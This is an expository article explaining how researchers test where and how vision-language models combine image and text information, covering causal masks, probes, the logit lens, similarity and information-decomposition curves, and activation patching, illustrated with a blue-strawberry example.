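# Testing how multimodal models combine images and text by intervening on their hidden states

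## How images and text meet inside a model, and what a hypothesis about it claims

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes more than one kind of data as input, such as images, sound and text. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, so it can answer a question about a photograph. The network has to combine the two inputs somewhere before it answers, and researchers disagree about how it does this. An integration hypothesis is a claim about where, by what route or in what form a model combines visual and text information. The disagreement matters in practice because vision-language models sometimes describe objects that are absent from the picture, and Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* that remedies which ignore the internal computation often suit one model and generalise poorly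 to others.

### Hidden states and attention

Most vision-language models run on a transformer, the network design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a position in a sequence and assigns it a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-VL-8B, a widely studied open model. After every layer the network holds one vector at each position, and this vector is the hidden state. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next as

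$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention step and $f_i^{\ell}$ the output of its feed-forward network, or MLP. Both steps add to the existing vector and do not overwrite it, so something written in layer 3 can still be present in layer 30. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

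The MLP works on each position separately, while attention combines information across positions. At each position, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the hidden state. It compares each query with the keys at the positions available to that query, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and sums the values using those weights. The result is added to the hidden state at the query's position. Each layer runs many such heads in parallel.

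In an ordinary transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. *Sightline* (2026), a study of data flow in language models, bases its theory on this fact. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information along the sequence. An ordinary transformer predicts the next word from the hidden state at the last position of the input, which the output layer converts into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Any information from the image that affects the answer must therefore reach that position through attention, in one step or several.

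### Three ways for an image to enter

In the most common design, the image becomes part of the text sequence. An image encoder, a separate network already trained on pictures, cuts the image into patches and computes a feature vector for each. A small connector then projects these vectors to the width of the language model's embeddings, and they join the words in the sequence as image tokens. The open model in *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) uses 256 image tokens for a picture 224 pixels square and 4,096 for one 896 pixels square. Developers build models this way largely to save money. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) justifies the choice by the savings from starting with an image encoder and language model that are already pretrained, often on trillions of tokens.

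Some newer models of this type feed the picture in more than once. Qwen3-VL, which follows a design called DeepStack, adds further visual features at the image positions after each of the first three layers. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry matters by recolouring one object from red to blue in only one of them. In the versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 and 32 billion parameters, recolouring the object in the input entry changed 65–74% of the answers about it, and recolouring it in the later entries changed none. In the original DeepStack model, the input entry changed 5% and the later entries 63%. Knowing where the architecture lets visual information enter is therefore not enough to tell which entry a trained model relies on.

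A second design brings in the image through cross-attention instead of placing it in the sequence. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) adds new cross-attention layers between the layers of a frozen language model. Their queries come from the text, and their keys and values come from the visual features. A gate multiplies each new layer's output by $\tanh(\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ starting at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original language model when training begins. In the more recent Llama-3.2-Vision, 8 of the 40 layers are cross-attention layers.

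*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong et al., 2026) compares the two designs and a variant that injects visual features into the language model's existing attention, all trained on identical data. Placing image tokens in the sequence gave the best overall results, with the widest margins on video and on reading text in pictures. Those tokens can attend to one another and change gradually from layer to layer, whereas injected features come fresh from the encoder at each layer and never attend to one another. A cross-attention model has no image positions, so a hypothesis about what happens at those positions in the middle layers has no direct counterpart there. Suharitdamrong and colleagues also note that most analyses of model internals cover only models that place image tokens in the sequence.

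The third option is to train one model on both images and text from the start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) calls such models native. In the early-fusion version, a single linear layer turns image patches into vectors and one transformer does the rest of the processing. Across 457 trained models, the paper found no inherent advantage in keeping a separate image encoder. In the usual training method, as *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes it, images and text alternate in one sequence and the model learns by predicting the next token, but the loss is computed only on text tokens. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) says the field has been moving towards native training and lists Llama 4 and Gemini among the examples.

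Papers use the same fusion label for different designs. The Phi-4 report calls its projected image tokens "mid-fusion", whereas *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reserves that term for features injected into the intermediate layers of a joint model. For testing a hypothesis, the important distinction is whether the image has its own positions in the sequence. It does in early-fusion models, so most of the reasoning about hidden states also applies to them. But no encoder has processed the picture beforehand, so the layers that handle the question must also recognise the objects in the picture, such as a strawberry.

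### The causal mask

Language models generate text from left to right, and a causal mask enforces that order by letting each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask adds minus infinity to the attention score of every later position before the scores become weights, which makes those weights exactly zero.

Most vision-language models place the image before the question. In these models, the causal mask prevents the image positions from containing any information about the question at any layer, which can be shown without running the model. Before the first layer, the vectors at the image positions come from the picture alone. In the first layer, those positions can attend only to one another and to any fixed text before them, so their new hidden states still don't depend on the question. The same argument applies to every later layer.

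In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that text placed after an image does not affect the hidden states at image positions. They swapped the text in Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B while holding the sequence length fixed, and the largest change in any image-position state, at any layer, was 0.0. When the text came first, swapping it changed deep image states by up to 155.7. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* that later text doesn't affect the keys and values at image positions either, so a system can compute them before the question arrives. Text before the image does change them, and in the same study a suitable prefix made the image representations better at tasks such as outlining the object that a phrase refers to. *Ask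 Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports that when the question appears both before and after the image, only the first copy affects the image states.

So when the image comes first, the model must combine it with the text later in the sequence, at the question positions, at the last position, or at the positions of the answer as the model writes it. The image positions cannot encode that the question is about colour, although they may well encode a strawberry and the colour blue.

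Whether a model can combine image and text at image positions depends on the attention mask as well as on the order of the inputs. PaliGemma removes the causal mask over the image and the question so that image tokens can take the task into account, which makes combination at image positions possible. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) includes variants in which image tokens attend to one another in both directions while text stays causal. In these variants, an image position still has no access to the words that come after it.

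### A blue strawberry

Suppose a model is given a picture of a blue strawberry and asked, "What colour is the strawberry?" The answer "blue" can come only from the picture, whereas "red" would come from what the model learned about strawberries in training. The example is from *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), which recoloured pictures of 575 everyday objects while preserving texture and shading. When asked about "this" object, the three models tested named the altered colour more than 80% of the time. When they were asked about "most" objects of the kind, accuracy fell from 84–87% with normally coloured pictures to 38–47% with recoloured ones, because the models often still gave the colour in the picture.

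Suppose the model answers "blue". In the direct account, the colour stays at the image positions through most of the network, and the last position reads it by attending to them in the later layers. In the mediated account, the position of the word "strawberry" in the question attends to the image somewhere in the middle layers and copies the colour. The last position then reads the colour from there, and by that stage the image positions no longer affect the answer.

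Studies have supported each account. Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded that in the LLaVA family of models, general visual information moves into the question's words in the lower layers, details of the relevant objects follow in the middle layers, and the result reaches the last position in the higher layers. Neo and colleagues had reported the direct route for object recognition. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) found that a single model, Qwen3-VL-4B, used the direct route to name objects and the mediated route to judge spatial relations. They did not test colour naming, so their result narrows the options for the strawberry but does not show which route the model uses.

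### Observing and intervening

The answer is "blue" on both accounts, so any test has to examine the network's internal states. Observation means recording activations from an unaltered run and analysing them, for instance by testing whether a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) can read the strawberry's colour at a given layer. Intervention means changing an internal quantity during a run, letting the remaining computation proceed, and comparing the answer with the original one. If a probe reads "blue" from the image positions at layer 25, the result is consistent with both accounts, because on the mediated account the colour may remain there after the question's words have taken it up. Activation patching tests this further by replacing those image states with states from a run on a yellow strawberry. If the answer changes to "yellow", later layers were using what the image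 positions held. If it stays "blue", the colour had probably already passed to other positions. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) reports both kinds of measurement on the same image states and finds that a property can be readable at a different depth from the one where swapping it affects the answer. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) points out that a probe may also pick up information the model doesn't use to answer.

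### Where, by what route, in what form

Hypotheses about integration often combine three claims that need different experiments. One is about which layers combine the image and text. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied recoloured objects such as the blue strawberry and located the decision between the seen and the remembered colour in a window of 7 to 16 layers, beginning 52–76% of the way through the network. The natural way to test such a claim is to repeat one intervention at every layer and find the depth at which its effect changes. Even a precise answer would not decide between the two accounts of the strawberry, since the last position could be reading from the image or from the question's words at the same layer.

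A claim about route specifies which tokens pass the colour on, and through which attention heads or MLPs. To test it, the experimenter varies both the layer and the place within it where they intervene. Lietzow and colleagues distinguish between claims that a component is sufficient and claims that it is necessary. A component is sufficient if putting its activation into another run produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed. A head can meet either condition without meeting the other. For example, if two heads both deliver "blue" to the last position, each may be sufficient while neither is necessary.

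The claim about form is the hardest to establish. The network might copy the colour, so that the vector for "blue" reaches the last position nearly unchanged. It might translate the colour from a visual code into the format that the written word "blue" would have produced. Or it might compute a result that depends on the picture and question together and that neither determines alone. These possibilities are difficult to tell apart when the picture contains only one strawberry. If a yellow lemon is added, the question has to determine which of the two colours is passed on, but that colour may still be a plain copy. To test form, an intervention must change one property and hold the rest constant. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes exchanging image tokens between regions showing squares of the same colour, which changed the encoded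 order of the objects but not their colours. The answers changed accordingly.

Two models can also use the same general route but implement it differently. Lietzow and colleagues found that the attention heads that select between "blue" and "red" in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT do so by shifting attention between image and text tokens. In PaliGemma, the content of the states they attend to changes instead. The attention mask is a plausible reason. PaliGemma's mask lets the states at image positions depend on the question, whereas a causal mask prevents this when the image comes first.

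## What layer-by-layer curves measure, and why they leave the mechanism open

The direct and mediated accounts of the blue strawberry differ on which positions the later layers use. Researchers often approach such questions by recording a model's activations on ordinary inputs, computing one number per layer and plotting it against depth to get a descriptive curve. What the number measures determines whether a peak or bend in the curve can be taken as the depth at which image and text combine.

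### Similarity

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between two hidden states $x$ and $y$:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If it rises across layers between image states and text states, the two modalities look like they are converging. But the measure ignores length and combines all directions into one number, so two states can have a cosine of 0.99 and still differ along the direction that separates blue from yellow.

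Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole sets of vectors. Each row of the matrix $X$ holds one item's state, the same row of $Y$ holds that item's state at another layer or in another modality, and each column has mean zero. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is high when items that resemble each other in $X$ also do so in $Y$. Suharitdamrong and colleagues relied on CKA for their finding that image tokens in the sequence change gradually with depth, while injected features jump from one layer to the next.

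Rotating or rescaling either set of hidden states leaves CKA unchanged. This is useful for comparing layers, but it means CKA can miss changes that matter to the mechanism. If a layer applied the same rotation to every image state, CKA between the states before and after would be 1, yet the next attention head would receive different content because it depends on particular directions. CKA also requires the rows of the two sets to correspond, so comparing a picture with a question usually means reducing each to a single vector first.

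### Probes

A researcher trains a separate probe at each layer. A typical one predicts a label from the hidden state $h$ as

$$\hat y=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$$

and the curve shows its accuracy on examples held out from training. High accuracy means that a linear function can recover the label from that state. The model's own later layers play no part in the measurement.

High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) fitted probes for the size of numbers in text-only models. The probes had 4,096 dimensions to fit 26 values and fit perfectly at every layer, so the curve did not distinguish one layer from another. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. A probe can succeed by memorising word identities, and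 the control task exposes this by assigning random labels to words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

A selective probe can pick up information the model doesn't use. Elazar and colleagues addressed this by intervening on the model, removing the directions a probe had found and measuring the change in performance. In vision-language research, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that many properties of diagrams are linearly decodable and treats their causal role as a separate question to test. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* likewise does not conclude that the model has solved the task internally just because parts of a solution are decodable.

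### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output matrix $W_U$ to a hidden state from a middle layer,

$$p_i^{\ell}=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^{\ell})$$

and returns the words with the highest scores. Implementations usually apply the model's final normalisation first. A variant called the tuned lens adds a learned linear correction for each layer.

The logit lens can describe a state only in single vocabulary tokens, and it reads every layer as if it had the last layer's format. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each visual token with word representations taken from inside the language model as it processed about three million captions. A visual token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that any of its five best matches fitted the image patch or something else in the picture. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and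 all the layers studied, 24% of visual tokens were interpretable with the logit lens and 68% with LatentLens.

The shapes of the two curves differ as well. Under the logit lens, interpretability starts low and climbs steeply in the later layers of most models. Under the alternative, most tokens are interpretable at every layer. The climb could suggest that the network turns vision into language late, but it depends at least as much on the lens as on the model. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that the logit lens decoded image patches in layers 26–28 as commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers subtracted a component common to text, the same patches decoded as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

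### Attention mass and entropy

Attention curves describe where a position's attention goes. Take a layer with $H$ heads, and let $a_h(t,j)$ be the weight that position $t$ gives to position $j$ in head $h$. The attention mass on a group of positions $G$, such as the image, is the average weight over heads, added up over the group:

$$M(G)=\sum_{j\in G}\frac{a_1(t,j)+\dots+a_H(t,j)}{H}$$

The entropy of one head's weights, $-\sum_j a_h(t,j)\log a_h(t,j)$, is low when a few positions receive nearly all the attention and high when the attention is spread over many positions.

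Both measures leave out the value vectors, which carry the content. A head can give 90% of its attention to image positions whose values are close to zero and add almost nothing to the hidden state. Averaging over heads can also hide a single important head. Suharitdamrong and colleagues found surprisingly similar curves of attention mass in two designs, one with image tokens in the sequence and one that injects visual features into the existing attention. They therefore attribute the first design's better results to the quality of its visual representations.

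The issue arose in text models before vision-language models. In 2019 Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in text models often correlate weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that different attention patterns can give similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one means by "explanation". The practical lesson for claims about the route information takes through a model is fairly narrow. Attention weights show which positions a head could draw on and how heavily it weights them, but not what it takes from them.

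### Entropy, dimension and curvature of hidden states

Another family of curves describes the shape of a whole cloud of hidden states. Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, compute three of them separately for image and text tokens. For matrix entropy, they stack the states of one layer into a matrix $Z$, form $ZZ^{\top}$ and divide it by its trace so that its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ sum to one. The entropy and the effective rank are

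$$S=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i,\qquad r_{\mathrm{eff}}=e^{S}$$

The effective rank is 1 if all the states lie along one direction, and $k$ if they spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions. Intrinsic dimension is a more local measure, the smallest number of directions needed to describe how the states vary near a given point.

Trajectory curvature follows each token through the layers. Let $u_\ell^{(i)}=z_{\ell+1}^{(i)}-z_\ell^{(i)}$ be the change in token $i$'s state after layer $\ell$. Curvature is the average angle between successive changes:

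$$\bar C_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\arccos\frac{u_\ell^{(i)}\cdot u_{\ell-1}^{(i)}}{\|u_\ell^{(i)}\|\,\|u_{\ell-1}^{(i)}\|}$$

None of these measures shows what the directions encode. For example, pictures of a blue strawberry and a yellow strawberry can give the same entropy, dimension and curvature at every layer.

### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition comes closest to measuring combination itself. It divides the information that two sources, vision $V$ and language $L$, carry about an outcome $Y$ into four parts:

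$$I(V,L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S$$

The redundant part $R$ is available from either source, the unique parts $U_V$ and $U_L$ are each available from only one, and the synergistic part $S$ (unrelated to the entropy above) is available only from both together. Suppose a question names a colour and asks whether the strawberry in the picture is that colour, with the same two colours equally likely in the picture and the question. Neither the picture nor the question alone helps predict the answer, but together they determine it, so the whole bit of information is synergy.

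Ordinary mutual information fixes only three quantities: the total, $I(V;Y)=R+U_V$ and $I(L;Y)=R+U_L$. A fourth condition has to come from a definition, and several exist. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, consider every joint distribution $Q$ that preserves each source's own relationship with the outcome, and define

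$$S=I(V,L;Y)-\min_Q I_Q(V,L;Y)$$

Synergy is then the information that disappears under the least informative pairing of the two sources.

The choice of variables matters as much as the definition. In their layer-by-layer analysis, Xiu and colleagues use the input embeddings as sources and the model's prediction, read from each layer with the logit lens, as the outcome. They find that synergy appears in the middle-to-late layers and spikes at the last. They left two models out of the plots because the lens gave no meaningful predictions for them. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, instead use each layer's hidden states as sources and the task label as the outcome, and conclude that synergy stays small throughout. Both groups analysed LLaVA-1.5-7B, on different datasets. Their curves don't strictly contradict each other, because "synergy at layer 31" refers to a different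 quantity in each analysis.

The estimates are also rough. On one task, the four terms in Wu and colleagues add up to about 20 bits. Information about an answer cannot exceed the answer's entropy, so if that total were literally correct, the task would need more than a million possible answers. The paper describes the decomposition as a proxy, and Xiu and colleagues call their method correlational.

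### What averaging over positions discards

Both decompositions first average all image positions into one vector and all text positions into another. Many similarity curves do the same. Suppose each object's position holds the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector. A blue strawberry beside a yellow lemon then has exactly the same average as a yellow strawberry beside a blue lemon:

$$\tfrac12\big[(s+b)+(l+y)\big]=\tfrac12\big[(s+y)+(l+b)\big]$$

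The average over image positions preserves which colours and shapes are present but loses which colour belongs to which shape, and the question about the strawberry depends on that pairing. It also dilutes local changes. With 256 image positions, a change to one moves the average by only 1/256 of that change, even if a later head attends only to that position.

### Two models with identical curves

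Better statistics would fix some of these problems, but not the deeper one, which is that two models can match on every statistic of their hidden states, attention weights and answers and still work differently.

Let $v$ stand for the strawberry's colour, $+1$ for blue and $-1$ for yellow. At some middle layer the image position holds $(v,0)$. An earlier layer has copied the colour to the word "strawberry", so the text position holds $(0,v)$. One attention head at the last position gives each of them a weight of 0.5, whatever these two coordinates contain. It computes a single number from each state with a weight vector $w$ and adds the weighted sum to the last position, where the answer is read off:

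$$o=\tfrac12\,w\cdot(v,0)+\tfrac12\,w\cdot(0,v)$$

In model A, $w=(0,2)$, so the head takes twice the second coordinate. In model B, $w=(2,0)$, so it takes twice the first. Both models give $o=v$, but model A follows the mediated account and model B follows the direct one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| State at the image position | $(v,0)$ | $(v,0)$ |
| State at the text position | $(0,v)$ | $(0,v)$ |
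| Attention weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Answer | $v$ | $v$ |
| Answer with $v=1$ and the text state set to $(0,0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Answer with $v=1$ and the image state set to $(0,0)$ after copying | 1 | 0 |

Every curve defined above is computed from the quantities in the first four rows, so it must be identical for the two models. A larger dataset would not help, because these quantities match for every input. On ordinary inputs the text coordinate always equals the image coordinate, so observation alone cannot show which one the head depends on. Setting the text state to zero removes this equality, and the two models then give different answers.

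An observer could tell the two models apart without intervening by recording the value vectors inside the head or inspecting $w$. In model A the image position contributes 0 and the text position contributes $2v$, and in model B these values are swapped. The argument therefore applies to statistics of hidden states, attention weights and outputs, which make up nearly all published curves, but not to every possible observation. In a deep network, though, recording the values shows only what a head wrote to the last position, not whether later layers use it.

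In trained networks too, being able to decode information does not show that the model uses it. Cacioli's models had their most orderly number representations in late layers, but shifting states there along the number direction had barely more effect than shifting them in a random direction. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues decoded spatial information from a pathway, but removing that pathway did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating features that only the probe relied on changed far fewer outputs than ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on.

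### Image states that settle early

In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh and colleagues computed entropy, intrinsic dimension and curvature in three model families, from 3 to 72 billion parameters. All three measures levelled off for image tokens after a short adjustment in the early layers, but kept changing for text tokens through the whole network. These geometric results suggest the plausible hypothesis that the later layers do little to the image tokens, and perhaps that a model could stop processing them partway to save computation.

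The researchers tested the first idea by combining image states from an earlier layer with text states from a later one and letting the model continue. Captions barely changed in meaning, even across large gaps between layers, and answers to visual questions changed little. Replacing the text states with earlier ones did more damage as the gap grew. So further processing of the image tokens added little that the output depended on. But this test cannot show whether later layers still read the image positions, because replacing the image states would also make no difference if the states of the question's words already contained all the image information needed.

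Removing the image tokens after a chosen layer tests that second possibility, because removal should be harmless if later layers no longer use the image. Early removal reduced performance in every setting, but by very different amounts. Single-token multiple-choice answers held up comparatively well. Exact answers that included the option's text suffered more. Captions lost much of their quality unless the image tokens stayed until late in the network, so the model was still using the image states after they had settled.

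Output length explains much of the difference. A model that answers with a single token needs the image for only one decision, while a model writing a caption can draw on the image again for each new word. Asking the model to reason in writing before answering did not compensate for the missing layers, and under severe truncation it made the final answers less accurate.

Some of the loss probably occurred because the model had not been trained to work with truncation. When the researchers fine-tuned truncated models to imitate the originals, captioning recovered substantially at most depths, but free-form answers about charts recovered much less, especially after early cuts. These results are compatible with the mediated account for the strawberry question, which has a one-word answer. However, a flat curve cannot establish that account, because the same flat curve appeared whether or not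 a task tolerated truncation.

### Closeness to a target is not use

In latent visual reasoning, a vision-language model generates a few continuous vectors, called latents, between processing the image and writing its answer. Training pushes each latent towards the visual embedding of the relevant image region. Researchers have also used the cosine similarity between a latent and this embedding to measure the latent's quality, assuming that a closer match gives a better answer.

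Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, trained five variants of this method on the same 3-billion-parameter model and compared them on V\*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details in cluttered scenes. Variants with higher cosine tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.94). The baseline had a cosine of 0.555 and answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Two variants that built up their latents in stages had a cosine of about 0.77 and answered 57.1% correctly.

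The researchers then corrupted the latents while the model was answering, by setting them to zero, adding noise or substituting latents from another question. No corruption changed accuracy by more than 4.2 points, or about eight questions, and for one of the staged variants every corruption improved it. Probes also decoded the answer much more accurately from the state that produces it (49–69%) than from the latent (33–42%, with chance at 25%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra training objective changed the language model through its shared weights, but that the model made little use of the latents the objective was meant to improve.

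The correlation is weaker evidence than the corruption test because it rests on only five variants, which fall into two clusters. Among the three variants without stages, accuracy rises slightly with cosine. It is therefore safer to conclude that cosine failed to track accuracy than that a higher cosine generally makes answers worse. The corruption result does not depend on the correlation, although with 191 questions it cannot exclude a small contribution from the latents. The cosine here is one number per trained model rather than a curve over layers, but readers of similarity curves often make the same inference that failed here, that a state resembling visual information must be supplying it to the answer.

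### The case for descriptive work

Descriptive curves take little compute, so they should come first when studying a new model. One run of a model yields hidden states at every position and layer, and all the statistics above can reuse them. By contrast, patching three groups of positions at each of 36 layers takes 108 more runs per example, not counting controls. Even the more elaborate lens of Krojer and colleagues needed only about 13 hours of one-off preparation per language model, then 29 milliseconds per image.

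Curves also suggest where to intervene and what to change. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls probes and lenses largely descriptive, but notes that researchers have since used the directions probes find to steer models. Suharitdamrong and colleagues saw in a frequency curve that image tokens in the sequence carried more fine detail, and used this to decide what to filter out in a later test. Some descriptive measures appear to be much better guides than others. In *Cosine Misleads*, the gap between the two probe accuracies correlated with how much each variant depended on its latents ($r=-0.93$ for the response to slight noise), though again across only five variants.

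Descriptive work can sometimes refute a hypothesis outright. If the hidden states at a layer contain no information about the colour in any form, nothing computed from those states alone can depend on it. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(v;f(h))\le I(v;h)$$

for any function $f$. The causal mask gives a clear instance, since it rules out combination at the image positions when the image comes first.

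Such refutations require that the information really be absent, and a failed probe is weak evidence of that. For example, a state could encode the colour as the product of two coordinates that are each random on their own. A linear probe would stay at chance, but a later MLP could compute the product. The information must also be absent from every position the later layers can read. If the colour is missing from the last position at layer 20, the model may still copy it from the image positions at layer 21.

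## Restoring hidden states after the image has been corrupted

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model, the donor run, into another, the recipient run. Researchers first applied it to vision-language models by giving the donor run an intact image and the recipient run a corrupted one. If copying a state restores the correct answer, that state carries some of the visual information that the corruption destroyed.

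### Three runs

The experimenter asks the same question in three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model gets the intact picture, and the experimenter records its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model gets a damaged picture and usually answers wrongly.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the damaged picture again, but the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at one layer and position with the clean one. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

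Repeating the patched run for every layer and position produces a map of where a clean state helps. A common score is the logit difference $\Delta$, the model's score for one answer minus its score for a competing answer. The total effect (TE) is what the damage cost, the indirect effect (IE) is what the patch gave back, and $R$ is the fraction recovered:

$$\mathrm{TE}=\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}},\qquad \mathrm{IE}=\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupted}},\qquad R=\frac{\mathrm{IE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

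For the blue strawberry, let $\Delta$ be the score for "blue" minus the score for "red". With the intact picture, $\Delta$ is 4.0. With the damaged picture, the model defaults to the usual color of strawberries and $\Delta$ drops to −1.0. Restoring the clean state at the word "strawberry" after layer 15 raises $\Delta$ to 2.0. The total effect is 5.0 and the indirect effect is 3.0, so restoring this one state recovers 60% of the drop in $\Delta$.

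Meng, Bau and colleagues developed the procedure for text and called it causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave the text-only model GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's words. The noise lowered the probability of the right completion by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

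Many later studies also measure probability, and their percentages are not comparable with those based on logit differences. If "blue" and "red" are the only candidates, the three logit differences in the strawberry example correspond to probabilities of 0.98, 0.27 and 0.88 for "blue", and the fraction recovered becomes 86% for the same runs. Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that push against the right answer. In one test on GPT-2 small in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), corruption had already reduced the probability of the right answer to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. As a result, the probability measure missed an attention head that was known to hurt performance and that the logit difference detected.

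The fractions recovered by restoring different states do not add up to 100%. A clean state from a late layer already contains the results of the clean layers before it, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A recovery of 60% after layer 15 therefore shows that visual information had reached the word "strawberry" by then, but not which layer brought it there. In the extreme case, restoring the last position after the last layer always recovers 100%.

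### Why restoring and inserting can disagree

The experiment can also be reversed by inserting hidden states from the corrupted run into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda treat restoring a clean state as a test of whether that state is enough to bring the behaviour back, and inserting a corrupted state as a test of whether the clean state is needed to maintain it. The two tests can give different results even in a very small circuit.

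Suppose two components, A and B, each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later component combines their outputs with either an AND, which gives 1 only if both are 1, or an OR, which gives 1 if at least one is 1.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with clean A restored | 0 | 1 |
| Clean run with corrupted A inserted | 0 | 1 |

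In the AND circuit, restoring A changes nothing because B is still corrupted, while inserting a corrupted A destroys the output. A study that only restored states would therefore miss A, even though the circuit needs it. In the OR circuit, restoring A brings the output back, but corrupting A does no harm because B still delivers the signal, so a study that only inserted corrupted states would miss A.

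Both AND and OR circuits are plausible inside a vision-language model. In a picture of a blue strawberry beside a yellow lemon, one component might carry the strawberry's location and another the colour at each location. The model would need both to name the strawberry's colour, so they would form an AND. Two attention heads that each copy "blue" to the last position would form an OR.

A positive result from restoring a hidden state shows only that the state is sufficient in the context of that run. The question's words stay intact throughout, and mild noise also leaves parts of the image intact. The restored state's effect may depend on all of these.

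Most of the vision-language studies below only restore clean states. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which examines how models judge whether an input is safe, patches in both directions and varies the strength of the patch:

$$\tilde h=(1-\epsilon)\,h_{\text{recipient}}+\epsilon\,h_{\text{donor}}$$

with $\epsilon$ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. At $\epsilon=1$ this is ordinary patching, and the smaller values show whether the verdict changes gradually or only once most of the state comes from the donor.

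### Noise or a matched picture

Researchers can corrupt any picture by adding Gaussian noise to its image tokens. They can instead swap in a minimally different picture, such as a yellow strawberry for the blue one, but this requires a matched pair for every question. The choice matters because patching reveals only information that differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of sentences about which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that represent the answer as a country. The two strawberry pictures differ only in colour, whereas a noisy picture differs from the clean one in colour, shape, location and whether any object is visible at all. A large recovery after adding noise therefore does not show which of these the restored state carried.

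The results also depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still give the right completion, which leaves little for a patch to restore. With too much noise, restoring a single state may have no effect.

Noise can disrupt the network's internal mechanisms as well as remove information. Zhang and Nanda showed this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Some attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and on clean sentences they give it 0.58 of their attention on average. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When they added noise to that word instead, the heads split their attention between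 the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the outputs of an earlier group of heads recovered the whole effect after a replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

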